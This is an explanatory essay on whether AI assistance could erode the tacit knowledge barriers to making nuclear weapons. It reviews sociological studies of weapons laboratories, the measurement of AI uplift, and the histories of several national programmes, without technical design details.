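# Whether AI assistance could erode tacit knowledge barriers to nuclear weapons

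## What is tacit knowledge, and why would it matter for nuclear weapons?

Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people gain by practice and that hasn't been fully written down, sometimes because it can't be. Explicit knowledge is held in words, diagrams, equations or software, which anyone can copy without the author's help. Since the 1990s, sociologists and historians have argued that making a nuclear weapon takes a good deal of tacit knowledge, and that this has slowed proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons or the ability to make them.

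Large language models, AI systems trained on vast quantities of text, make the argument more pressing because they can explain a difficult document, answer follow-up questions and supply background that the reader lacks. If a group had a complete and accurate description of a nuclear weapon but still could not make one, an AI that can explain the description might or might not help, depending on what the description left out and why.

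### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." The clearest examples are physical skills. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to say how, and she can have an entirely wrong theory of it without riding any worse.

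Polanyi traced this to the way attention works. In a skilled act, a person attends to the whole and relies on many small movements and sensations without attending to them. If their attention shifts to the parts, the performance breaks down. A batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball, for example, misplays the stroke. Recognition works the same way. Medical students learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they cannot use this knowledge until they have learnt to apply it at the bedside. Polanyi also gave the example of Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed documents from the wartime bomb project to the Soviet Union. Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking.

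Polanyi argued that people can teach skills they cannot fully put into words. In his view, instruction succeeds only through the pupil's own intelligent effort to carry it out, and through that effort the pupil discovers what the teacher could not tell him. Polanyi granted that observers can break a skill down into its movements and that doing so may help in training, but a learner who has mastered every movement must still find the knack of combining them.

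The concept also had a political purpose. Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, that Polanyi feared governments would take over the planning of science and held that only practising researchers had the knowledge to run it. Nuclear weapons fit badly with that view, because states have acquired the tacit knowledge they needed by employing people who had it or paying people to develop it.

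### The laser that nobody built from a paper

Polanyi argued mostly from everyday examples. The best-known field evidence comes from the sociologist Harry Collins, who studied how physicists learned to build a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970, after two years of secrecy. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and interviewed their members at length, as he reports in *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974). He later visited the North American laboratories where the technique had originated. The case suited his purpose because it was easy to tell whether a laser worked. The work was also small in scale. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

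Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits and telephone calls or by taking in one of its people. A single visit was often not enough, and teams went home, failed and came back.

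Some of this was ordinary rivalry. Scientists told Collins that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and a member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article never contains enough to let anyone else do the work. But openness would not have solved the whole problem, because the builders did not know which features of their lasers mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly, which a British group found impossible. Yet lasers worked perfectly well with electrodes that another British group had filed roughly from templates and an American group had made from lengths of aluminium banister rail.

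In a footnote, Collins reports that respondents twice tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. Both attempts failed. A language model trained on every paper about a technique is somewhat similar to those go-betweens, since it has never built anything either. But it draws on far more text than any one person has read, and its user can keep rephrasing a question long after a person would have lost patience.

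The study has limits, and Collins listed most of them himself. He chose a new and experimental field, where he expected tacit knowledge to be easy to see, and he did not claim that building the laser from publications was impossible. People with enough ability and equipment could also reinvent it. A British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version. The literature also improved, and by the time Collins wrote, one journal had published unusually full instructions, including scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university group that set out to follow them began by telephoning the authors to check that the stated tolerances were correct.

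A later case shows how long the difficulty can last even when the experts are willing to help. Physicists in Moscow had reported since about 1980 that sapphire crystals vibrate for an extraordinarily long time after being set ringing, but Western laboratories could not reproduce the measurement. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed a group at Glasgow University that spent a week in Moscow in 1998 and then hosted a Moscow physicist in its own laboratory for a week. Neither visit produced the result. The physicist returned in the summer of 1999, and the measurement succeeded after another week of long days at the apparatus. A member of the Glasgow team then repeated it at Stanford with no Russian present. Collins attributed the twenty-year delay partly to missing tacit knowledge and partly to distrust across the Cold War divide.

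### Three reasons why knowledge stays tacit

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995), a study that draws on interviews with weapons designers, defines tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly." Carrigan (2007) quotes this definition in *Learning to build the bomb*. It covers two very different kinds of knowledge. Someone may yet write down what has only gone unrecorded, but a better document will not help with knowledge that cannot be put into words.

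Collins came to think that his early work had failed to distinguish these cases, and in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) he separated three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could tell others but do not, either because they are keeping it secret or because they do not realize the others need to hear it. A host who forgets to warn a guest that the shower tap turns the wrong way has this kind of knowledge. Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living among those who have it. People need it to speak a language in a way that native speakers find natural, or to cycle through traffic, where they have to sense what local drivers expect of them.

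Collins explains in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that relational and somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit. Someone can draw out relational knowledge by asking the right question, or capture a somatic skill such as balance by working out the physics and programming a machine with it. Collective knowledge cannot be made explicit "as far as we can foresee", by which he meant that he saw no way to get there in small steps from what is known now, though he did not rule out a breakthrough. The three kinds usually occur together. A machine could do much of a master baker's work, for example, but the judgement of how far a loaf may vary and still pass as a good one belongs to the community that eats bread. The three also feel the same to a learner, because each seems to require time with someone who knows. Collins added that much of what the laser builders lacked had been relational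 knowledge.

If most of what a newcomer to nuclear weapons work lacks is relational knowledge, the barrier consists largely of information that nobody has asked about or that others have kept secret, and it could weaken as more people write more of it down. Collins found relational knowledge the least theoretically interesting of the three types. *At the margins of tacit knowledge* (Lynch, 2013) examines it more closely because it blurs the line between tacit and explicit knowledge, since a secret is tacit only for people who don't know it. Governments have kept a great deal about nuclear weapons secret, so an outsider may find it hard to tell whether he lacks a skill or just a document.

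Turner (2013), in *Taking the collective out of tacit knowledge*, disputes Collins's claim that some tacit knowledge is collective, arguing that his evidence shows people learning from one another but doesn't show that a group itself possesses knowledge. Turner may well be right about the philosophy, but the practical lesson barely changes because the learner needs other people on either account.

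### Black-boxing

Whether a task requires tacit knowledge can also change over time. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA. In its early days, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands", who through training and experience could make the reaction work where colleagues failed. The method later became standard, and manufacturers built it into a machine. A newcomer today needs some training on that machine but does not need to have studied under the inventor. Building a skill into a machine, program or product so that others can use it without having the skill is called black-boxing.

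Building a particle accelerator also once depended on hands-on experience. In the 1930s, Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on its cyclotron, but other laboratories often could not build one without hiring someone who had worked on Lawrence's. Industrial firms can now buy accelerators. The TEA laser was on sale within a few years of its announcement. Only one British laboratory had bought one by the time Collins wrote, and it did so after failing to build its own.

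So the boundary of tacit knowledge moves, mostly in one direction, but someone who buys a black box has not necessarily learnt what it replaced. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of Collins, distinguishes knowledge from the task it is about. A robot that rides a bicycle by formula has no bearing on what a human cyclist knows. Similarly, a laboratory with a PCR machine can copy DNA, but if the machine breaks down or the samples are strange, it may be as helpless as any laboratory was before the machine existed. Black boxes also tend to appear where many customers want the same thing done, as with PCR, which had a huge lawful market. Nuclear weapons have no lawful market, although some of the general-purpose tools that a weapons programme uses do.

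### What a weapons programme needs

A nuclear weapons programme needs fissile material, either enriched uranium or plutonium. It needs expertise in physics, chemistry, materials and electronics, and Dennis stresses that people who have never built a bomb must still bring tacit knowledge from these older fields. It needs money, sites, and an organisation that can keep specialists together and manage a large construction project. It also needs time, and an illicit programme must avoid being found and stopped during that time.

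Knowledge, tacit or otherwise, is thus one requirement among several, and states have shown that they can develop it from scratch. The makers of the first atomic bombs had no experience of making them and learned on the job, with the resources of a very large country behind them. Dennis therefore calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show-stopper. A programme without such knowledge will probably fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer.

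He was thinking of states that have money, time and usually a civilian nuclear industry. A non-state group, such as a terrorist organisation, acts without a government's territory, industry or protection. A government can tolerate several years of costly failure, but the same years might end the project of a small group in hiding. A barrier that only slows a state could therefore come close to stopping such a group.

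### Uplift

The usual measure of what AI adds is uplift, the increase in what a person or group can do with AI over what they could do with the other resources they have. If *p*₁ is the chance that certain people complete a task with AI and *p*₀ is the chance that the same people complete it without AI, the uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀. A high *p*₁ does not by itself show that the uplift is large. For example, if 60 per cent of a class can solve a problem with an AI's help and 58 per cent can solve it with a textbook and a search engine, the uplift is only 2 percentage points. A transcript in which a model correctly explains a sensitive subject is evidence only about *p*₁, and the same explanation may have been available in libraries for decades.

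Researchers measure the difference AI makes by giving it to one group and withholding it from a comparable one. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot study of this kind at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Some employees carried out laboratory work with an AI reasoning model, while a control group had only the internet. The researchers chose real laboratory work because, they argue, skill is often a bigger obstacle than knowledge for untrained people in biology. A quiz would not have measured that skill. With AI's help, people might score much higher on a quiz and still be no better at building a laser that works, which was Collins's test.

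Uplift depends as much on who is using the model as on the task. An experienced engineer may gain little from a model because she already knows most of what she could learn from it, while a novice may gain a lot and still be far from succeeding. A state can hire specialists, so its *p*₀ already reflects their help, but a small group's may reflect little more than a library and an internet connection. Uplift on one step also does not automatically carry over to the whole project. A group that cannot get fissile material has no chance of making a weapon, with or without AI, so its uplift on the whole project is zero however much its members learn from the model.

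## What did sociologists find inside the weapons laboratories?

How much a group with fissile material would still have to learn depends on what weapons designers know and how they come to know it. Between 1989 and 1991, MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current or retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. Most came from the two American design laboratories. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, built the first atomic bombs, and Livermore, in California, opened in 1952. Some of the interviewees were designers and others were computing specialists who supported them. The study came out in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 1995, and MacKenzie (1996) reprinted it with light editing in *Knowing Machines*.

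The two researchers had no security clearance and did not seek one. They asked designers how they work and what they rely on, and avoided the features of particular weapons. They couldn't check the designers' accounts against secret records, but they compared the interviews with the published history of wartime Los Alamos and the record of how other countries later acquired the bomb.

### Uninventing the bomb

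MacKenzie and Spinardi thought the world could, in a limited sense, "uninvent" nuclear weapons. The conventional view is that the knowledge of how to make them is permanent, and a group of prominent American defence scholars compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to that of fire. MacKenzie and Spinardi agreed about explicit knowledge, because so many copies now exist, but not about tacit knowledge, which lasts only as long as people practise it and teach it to others. If all design and production stopped for long enough (they suggest two generations), the skill might die out with the last people who had it. Engineers who wanted the weapons back might have drawings, reports and even some old warheads to look at, but they would still have to work out again much of how to make them.

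They draw a comparison with archaeologists who have taught themselves to make Stone Age flint tools. These archaeologists cannot be sure that they have recovered the old skill rather than developed a new one with similar results.

The thesis is about forgetting, but it also applies to proliferation, because a newcomer is in much the same position as those later engineers. If people with a complete archive could not simply follow it, a group with far fewer documents could not either, and an AI model trained on public text also starts with far fewer.

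MacKenzie and Spinardi qualified the claim. Later engineers would know that the weapons had once worked, which would help them persist when early attempts failed. Nuclear power and conventional weapons work would preserve some of the relevant skills. They also could not rule out an easier route to a crude weapon, and whether one exists remains in dispute. They took no view on whether a long break was desirable or likely.

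### A plan for forty people

The physicists who planned the first bomb expected the design work to be fairly easy. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, wrote that "three experienced men and perhaps an equal number of younger ones" could solve the theoretical problems. That autumn the physicist John Manley drew up plans for a laboratory of 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries, and Oppenheimer enlarged them only slightly. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought the rest would be obvious once there was enough plutonium.

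Less than three years after Manley made his plans, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of the growth had little to do with tacit knowledge. The laboratory took on purifying plutonium, for instance, which could have been done at another site. But MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in a summary for The Independent that many of the new staff were there for engineering work the physicists had underestimated. The laboratory started out rather like a university physics department and grew into a large organisation in which most people had narrow jobs. It hired an entomologist, for example, because biologists were good at handling tiny samples.

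These numbers are easy to overinterpret. Oppenheimer's half-dozen people were only meant to solve the theoretical problems, so Manley's plan is the fairer comparison. A job can also grow because explicit knowledge is missing. According to the US Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an official biography, Oppenheimer soon realised that the critical difficulty was a lack of good experimental data. Once such data are published, other people can look them up without being experimenters themselves. MacKenzie and Spinardi agree that filling such gaps was important. They also acknowledge that the physicists may have lacked only what metallurgists and engineers had already written down. They doubt this, but call their conclusion tentative because historians of the project had not been trying to answer that question.

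One episode fits the sociologists' argument better. Part of the work involved the study of fluids. The physicists were among the best in the world, but few of them had much experience in this area, and their early efforts were too formal and mathematical. Geoffrey Taylor, who had long experience of such problems, came over from Britain to help. By one account, most of the simple, intuitive ideas that gave them a real understanding came from discussions with him.

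### What designers meant by judgement

By the late 1980s weapons design had become more routine, and some people in the laboratories found it dull. Designers relied on large computer programs, called codes, to simulate nuclear explosions. A modern American code had between 100,000 and a million lines, and most of the physics behind it was well established. One might expect such a code to leave little room for tacit knowledge.

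Weapons designers said that every computer code used to model a nuclear explosion contains approximations, because too many processes interact for even the fastest computer to calculate everything from basic physics. One designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that he could not even write down all the relevant equations, much less solve them. Another estimated that the codes accounted for 95 per cent of what happens at best, and sometimes only half.

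Until 1992 the final check on a code was a nuclear test. The energy released almost never matched the prediction exactly, and designers thought a prediction "pretty good" if it was within 25 per cent of the measured energy. When code and test disagreed, they adjusted the code to fit the measurements. Nobody used a new code until it could reproduce the results of earlier tests.

This procedure was harder than it sounds, because a code could match a test and still be wrong. A test gave only the total effect of everything that happened in a very short time. Designers could not put instruments where they most wanted them, and the measurements they did get were uncertain. Several different models could produce the same total, and one that worked for one weapon could be badly wrong about the next. Sometimes a weapon released much less energy than predicted, and designers could not explain why.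 At other times a code gave the right answer and they didn't know why.

Designers interpreted such results using what they called judgement, a feel for what will work, which parts of a code to trust, and how much it matters that a weapon has aged or that a factory has made a part slightly differently. If a code has matched twenty tests and a designer applies it to something slightly outside their range, the code will still produce a number, and an experienced designer will have some sense of whether to believe it.

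Younger designers at the laboratories took their simulations and their readings of test results to senior colleagues for confirmation. No design went into production without intensive review.

Few people had the skill, and it took a long time to acquire. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s and had never had more than eighty. Another counted about seventy across the two laboratories. A recruit with a relevant physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained.

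One designer set out to write a classified textbook of nuclear weapons design and found that he couldn't. "It's too dynamic," he explained. MacKenzie and Spinardi take this as a sign that some of the knowledge is hard to write down. But this was only one man's attempt, and his reason is ambiguous. He may have meant that designers cannot put what they know into words, or only that the words would soon be out of date, in which case a larger team that kept revising the book might have succeeded.

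Production workers had tacit knowledge of their own. Written specifications never covered everything, and people in the plants learned to work out what was missing. For one manufacturing step, engineers tried several instruments and found none that equalled the human eye. Parts also picked up small nicks and scratches, and it would have cost too much to discard or fully test every damaged part. The plants sent reports to the designers, who decided whether the damage mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each weapon system.

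### Learning by testing

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson moved to Livermore in 1987 to study its scientists. In *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, an essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, he calls nuclear testing "the locus of apprenticeship" and writes that the laboratory was testing its people as much as its weapons. In an interview that MacKenzie and Spinardi quote, a designer told Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty made it onto the test schedule, and that he had seen men cry over how colleagues received their ideas.

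Laura McNamara, an anthropologist who arrived at Los Alamos as a doctoral student in 1997, describes something similar there. Preparing a test could take from six months to five years, and *Representing Time* (McNamara, 2002) explains that the preparations overlapped, so novices always had work to join. Through this work they picked up technical skills and the intuitions and language they needed to work with everyone else. Experienced staff had regular chances to show that they still knew what they were doing.

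The laboratories had worked without tests before, when the United States voluntarily stopped testing for three years from 1958. Older interviewees told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people came to trust their codes more then, especially young designers whose senior colleagues had left. After testing resumed, designers found they had severely underestimated the effects of ageing on many of their weapons. In 1995 a senior designer told Gusterson that beginners who rely on a code are like drunk drivers, because they trust their own judgement when they shouldn't. Much the same could be true of a novice with an AI model, who may get a confident answer and have no experience to check it against.

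### How far to believe the designers

At the time of the interviews, the laboratories were fighting off a ban on testing, so a designer who said that only long experience and testing can produce good designers was also defending his own job. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this and suggest taking some of the testimony "with a pinch of salt". But they point out that the minority of laboratory staff who supported a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Nor did the computing specialists argue that the codes were enough, though they might have been expected to.

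Gusterson's account offers the sceptic more support. In the 1980s Livermore insisted that it could not vouch for ageing weapons without testing them. In May 1993 Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, called the laboratory directors to a two-day meeting and invited three physicists who favoured a ban to argue with them. On the second afternoon one of the directors offered to keep the weapons reliable without tests if the laboratories had the same resources as before. Within a decade Livermore had reversed its position and persuaded its staff to accept the new one. Its interests seem to have shaped its claims about testing, at least in part.

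Its claims about judgement changed much less. Senior managers still told Gusterson that the reliability of the weapons ultimately depends on expert judgement. Ray Kidder, the only Livermore designer who dissented publicly during the 1980s, had also relied on such judgement when he told Congress that experienced designers could keep the weapons reliable without tests, as long as the country remanufactured them as they aged. So people on both sides of the test-ban debate thought experience mattered, but they disagreed over whether it had to come from testing.

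The designers' background is a bigger obstacle to applying the findings to a non-state group. All but the oldest had spent their careers on sophisticated weapons. The armed forces wanted warheads that were small and light for their power, which pushed designers close to the point where slight changes could make a weapon fail. Everyone involved agrees that such designs need experienced judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that simpler weapons are more forgiving and that the role of judgement in designing them is "more disputable".

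The ten years it takes to train an American designer are a poor guide to how long a terrorist group would need, because the group would not be trying to match an American warhead. But it might still need tacit knowledge. The wartime bombs were simple by later standards, and their makers still ran into one practical problem after another. However, they were building such weapons for the first time, and people have since turned some of the old skills into written procedures or built them into machines. The interviews cannot show how much difference that makes.

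### After the tests stopped

On 23 September 1992, Los Alamos carried out its last test before the American moratorium. MacKenzie and Spinardi warned that even without disarmament, the country might lose much of its designers' knowledge by accident. Some designers shared the worry. In 1993 Los Alamos gathered 22 leading current and retired staff to discuss its future, and one of them said that there would be no shortage of people willing to certify untested weapons, particularly their own designs.

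McNamara replied to the thesis in *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), after six years of observation at Los Alamos. Between 1993 and 1996 the laboratory hired about 115 scientists and engineers while more than 400 left. Yet nearly fifteen years into the moratorium, she judged the weapons programmes "remarkably healthy". She thought the thesis treated tacit knowledge too narrowly, as technical skill, and neglected the community that keeps it going.

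Designers did not build their own devices or run their own tests. A complicated test could involve hundreds of people, including machinists, geologists, crane operators and secretaries, and McNamara writes that no single person understood everything about conducting one. Each had to know where they fitted in and how to work with the rest, which they learned by taking part. This knowledge would not have appeared in a list of everyone's separate skills, and it resembles what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi had also called judgement communal, but they meant mainly the small circle of designers.

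If McNamara is right, a laboratory can survive the loss of many experts as long as it keeps recruiting people and giving them work to do together. It would also mean that even a very good designer could bring a small group only one part of a laboratory's knowledge, and would have nobody there to work with on the rest.

The American laboratories found new work in stockpile stewardship, a programme that combines computer simulation with experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. In the late 1990s, senior designers at Los Alamos set up a two-year course for novices, who had to write a thesis and defend it before the designers. The lecturers taught physics and told stories about embarrassing failures and ideas that had unexpectedly worked. Gusterson also found new forms of apprenticeship at Livermore. The skills had changed, but many had survived, although the tacit knowledge thesis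 suggested they might disappear.

Some expertise did fade. The physicists who had designed the instruments for underground tests had less to do and few successors, and most members of one such group at Los Alamos retired between 1996 and 2000. A senior designer complained to McNamara that tests had once shown who the real experts were, and asked who would certify their replacements. No one could set off a weapon to check whether the programmes were working. According to a 2012 Department of Energy report that Gusterson mentions, experiments on the giant laser that Livermore had built under stockpile stewardship were not producing the energy that the codes predicted.

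The moratorium was a mild test of the thesis, because MacKenzie and Spinardi had imagined two generations without any design or production. The American laboratories stayed open, on a stewardship budget that began at $4.5 billion a year and later passed $8 billion. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that making disarmament hard to reverse requires a country to unmake the whole weapons complex, including its materials and institutions, and that the erosion of tacit knowledge is one part of this.

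The laboratories also tried to save the old knowledge by archiving drawings and reports and filming veterans talking about past projects. McNamara watched a retired scientist annotate data from a 1980s test for people without test experience, who might not know what could have affected the data's quality. "This is all in my head," he told her. Collins would call this relational knowledge, since the man could explain it once he saw that others would need it. McNamara doubts that archives can preserve much more than this, because a document written for a particular test loses much of its meaning once the people who used it have moved on.

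The recording also worried people outside the laboratories. In 1999 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* warned that the laboratories were developing a computer network of weapons knowledge so complete that a foreign spy could steal nearly every American design secret from it, but the laboratories never built the network.

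## What happened when later programmes had the documents?

Fears that a spy could steal the American designs assume that his employers could use them. Several later programmes came close to testing this assumption, because they started with a description of a working weapon or with access to the people and records behind one. If explicit knowledge were enough, such a programme should finish quickly and build a close copy. If tacit knowledge matters too, its staff have to redevelop it, and MacKenzie and Spinardi see no reason in principle why that should be easier than the first time. They also expect copies to differ from the originals, since a written design leaves gaps that each team fills in its own way.

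Their study supplies most of the dates and staff numbers in the table below. The Soviet total comes from the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Holloway is a historian who met several of the bomb's makers. The last column is only a rough guide, because some figures cover weapons specialists and others include miners and builders.

| Programme | Help with weapon design | Start to first test | People |
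|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None from an earlier programme | 3 years (1942–45) | About 3,000 technical staff at Los Alamos |
| Soviet Union | Fuchs's documents | 4 years (1945–49) | Over 600,000 in the whole programme by 1951 |
| Britain | Los Alamos veterans and a manual written from memory | 5 years (1947–52) | Over 1,000 on weapons work by 1952 |
| France | None known | 5 years (1955–60) | Over 750 in 1957, not counting plutonium production |
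| China | Soviet briefings and some papers | 9 years (1955–64) | Several hundred thousand in the whole programme |

### One spy, two programmes

Klaus Fuchs helped both the Soviet Union and Britain build their first bombs. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a description and a detailed diagram of the bomb the Americans were about to test. Later that year the papers reached Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, and a few colleagues he trusted. They were already working on their own design but decided that a copy would be safer. Khariton told Holloway that they were under pressure to be quick.

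Copying turned out to be a large job. When Khariton asked for 70 people for the new weapons laboratory, he had to explain why he needed so many, and he eventually needed many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not reduced the experimental work much, because his teams still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Most of the trouble came from practical engineering problems. The physicists knew little about mass production, and in 1948 General Dukhov, an experienced mechanical engineer, took charge of that side of the work.

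Khariton was a witness with a stake in who got credit for the Soviet bomb. In the 1990s former intelligence officers claimed that credit, and the scientists were so angry that they published the secret record of their own achievements, as History Today's *Catching Fuchs* recounts. They admitted that the intelligence had helped them avoid false leads, but said it had left them many questions to solve.

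Secrecy also makes the Soviet case a poor test of what documents can do. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, could not tell his staff where the information came from, and many of them believed that another Soviet group had been working on the same problems. An engineer who never saw Fuchs's papers might have struggled even if the papers were complete. The scientists may also have repeated some of the work to check the intelligence. Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the project, had suspected that earlier intelligence from Britain was a trap, and the scientists knew they might suffer if the bomb failed, so they might well have repeated an experiment even if they thought the stolen answer was right. According to one story, Beria drew up a list of punishments before the first test and, when it succeeded, replaced "execution" with the name of a medal. Holloway doubts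 that the list existed, but thinks the story shows how the scientists saw their situation.

According to Physics Today (1996), the finished bomb differed only slightly from the American one, and the first bomb of native Soviet design came later. On this point the case favours explicit knowledge, since the Soviet team managed to follow the plans.

Britain had Fuchs himself. He was one of the British scientists at Los Alamos, who numbered 19 according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Another was William Penney, who later led the British project and, as Historic England (2022) notes, had flown as an observer on the attack on Nagasaki. After the United States ended the collaboration in 1946, members of the group wrote a manual from memory because they had to leave the written records behind. They hoped it would spare Britain "all the laborious Los Alamos work". Fuchs was especially useful because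 he remembered a great deal as a result of his spying and had taken some papers with him.

The manual gave a clear list of the bomb's components and the principle behind it, but the team often did not know how to make what it described. Its members had worked in many parts of Los Alamos but not all of them, and they met practical engineering problems even in areas where they felt confident. A plan from November 1944 called for a research establishment of fewer than 400 people to handle both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 staff, not counting industrial workers. MacKenzie and Spinardi write that the team raced against time in the last year and solved serious problems only at the last moment.

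Some of the delay had nothing to do with tacit knowledge. The numerical results of the American experiments had stayed at Los Alamos, so the British had to repeat the experiments, when a copy of the figures would have been enough. Other parts of the British government were reluctant to release skilled staff. Penney changed the bomb's design in 1950 because of worries about safety in the air, and the team changed it again in 1951, so the differences between the British and American bombs are weak evidence that copying is hard.

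### France and China

France had less help from earlier programmes. Some French scientists had joined the wartime project, but they had worked on producing fissile material, and MacKenzie and Spinardi found no evidence that France copied anyone's weapon. The French programme's staff tripled in the two years after 1957, and two participants later said they had aimed to measure what happens in a nuclear explosion as well as to cause one. France still took about as long as Britain had with its veterans. That doesn't necessarily mean the veterans made little difference, because France started eight years later and could draw on whatever nuclear science had become public in the meantime.

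*Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) reports that from 1957 Soviet aid to China covered warhead design and production as well as the making of fissile material. Before this more recent archival work, historians had long thought that China received almost no help with design. Its scientists remembered the Soviet weapons designers who came to advise them as "mute monks who would read but not speak", although two of these advisers left behind some shredded but legible papers when they went home in 1960. According to the Nuclear Museum, a Soviet delegation also came to Beijing in June 1958 to explain how a nuclear weapon is made. China therefore had an explanation from people with first-hand experience, though it never got the prototype Moscow had promised. The Soviet government withdrew that offer in June 1959, and its last nuclear advisers left in August 1960.

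Historians disagree about how much the withdrawal mattered. Shen and Xia call it a significant setback. Many projects stopped or started late because China lacked the expertise, the equipment had not arrived or the designs were unfinished. *China's Nuclear Programme* cites Liu and Liu, who concluded that China was still on course for a test in 1964 or 1965. There is even less agreement on how much time the aid had saved. Soviet leaders and scientists claimed at least 15 years, a figure that *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* rejects.

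The design also took less time than the nine years in the table. Zhang (2024), in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, dates the official start of the programme to January 1955, but the weapons institute began to work on the science of the bomb only in early 1960. It had a preliminary theoretical design by March 1963, and China tested the bomb in October 1964. Measured from early 1960, the work took slightly less than five years, about as long as in Britain and France.

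China started with trained people. Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, a review of recent books on the programme, credits Zhang's history with bringing out the particular strengths of Chinese experts who had been overseas. Carrigan finds the same pattern in almost every successful programme. States rarely recruited foreigners for important work, but they sent their own scientists abroad, often to civilian laboratories, and then brought them home. South Africa, for example, had five laboratory heads who had trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory. They had not learnt to build a bomb there, but they had gained experience in related work that weapon plans would not have given them.

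China also kept funding the programme lavishly through the Great Leap Forward, Zhao writes, while at least 30 million people starved to death. Physicists in the programme earned several times as much as those outside it.

### A proven design and a full archive

Pakistan is the closest thing to a test of whether a good design is enough. American officials said that China gave it the detailed design of a bomb, reportedly one that had worked in a Chinese test in 1966. Pakistan still needed several years to master it. One official compared the design to a recipe, which does not guarantee that a cook's first cake will succeed. Dennis adds that, according to news reports, China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, but he thinks the gift hardly speeded up Pakistan's programme.

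The evidence is also weakest for this case. It comes from press reports and from officials who did not have to show what they knew, and Dennis himself adds the condition that the reports are true. Nobody outside the programme can say how complete the design was, how many people worked from it, or how hard Pakistan was trying to finish at any given time.

The evidence about Livermore is much better. When the laboratory opened in September 1952, staff with the right clearances could consult the diagrams and data that Los Alamos had built up over nine years. Los Alamos also gave it some technical help. But relations between the two laboratories were poor, which made it harder for their staff to work together in person, and few of Livermore's new staff had designed a weapon. The director, Herbert York, was 32. Edward Teller ran weapons design, according to Physics and History's *Oops, Livermore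 fizzles* (2020). He was a Los Alamos veteran, but he had spent much of the war on the idea of a hydrogen bomb and had little practical experience.

Livermore's first test, on 31 March 1953, was so weak that more than half of the tower holding the device was left standing, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's own history. A second test failed eleven days later. Livermore had promised to be a laboratory of new ideas, and Physics and History's *Koon* (2020) records that the director of Los Alamos asked, "Where are the new ideas?" In 1954 Livermore's first hydrogen bomb released about a tenth of the energy its designers expected. The laboratory had its first success in March 1955 and began to win trust as a design organisation in 1956.

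Dennis concludes that well-trained people with full access to classified information could still find it difficult to make a weapon. Livermore's staff did find it difficult, but they had deliberately chosen untried designs, which can fail even when experienced designers work on them. A fairer test would have been to ask Livermore to build an existing Los Alamos weapon from the records alone, and nobody did that. The failures do show that newcomers with an archive of past designs still lacked the judgement to depart from them safely. A group that wanted only one crude weapon might have less need to do so.

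### Waiting for material

Livermore could use the national stock of fissile material, but the other programmes with well-documented histories had to produce their own while they worked on design. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that nobody can tell how long design alone would have taken if the material had been available from the start. Urgency, money, equipment and existing skills also affect the time, so they decline to say how many years designing a weapon takes.

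The Soviet programme shows how large this problem is. In August 1945 the government did not know where it would find enough uranium. About half of the 600,000 people in the 1951 figures were prospecting for uranium or mining it, and more than 200,000 others worked in construction. Only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the fissile material plants combined. The programme was lucky to find a hundred tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which Kurchatov believed had saved a year on the first experimental reactor.

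Kurchatov had hoped for a bomb in 1947. Problems closed the first plutonium reactor for a year, and according to the Nuclear Museum it did not work satisfactorily until the autumn of 1948. The bomb test came less than a year later, in August 1949. The designers may have spent much of those four years waiting for plutonium. If so, better documents about the weapon would not have brought the test forward by much.

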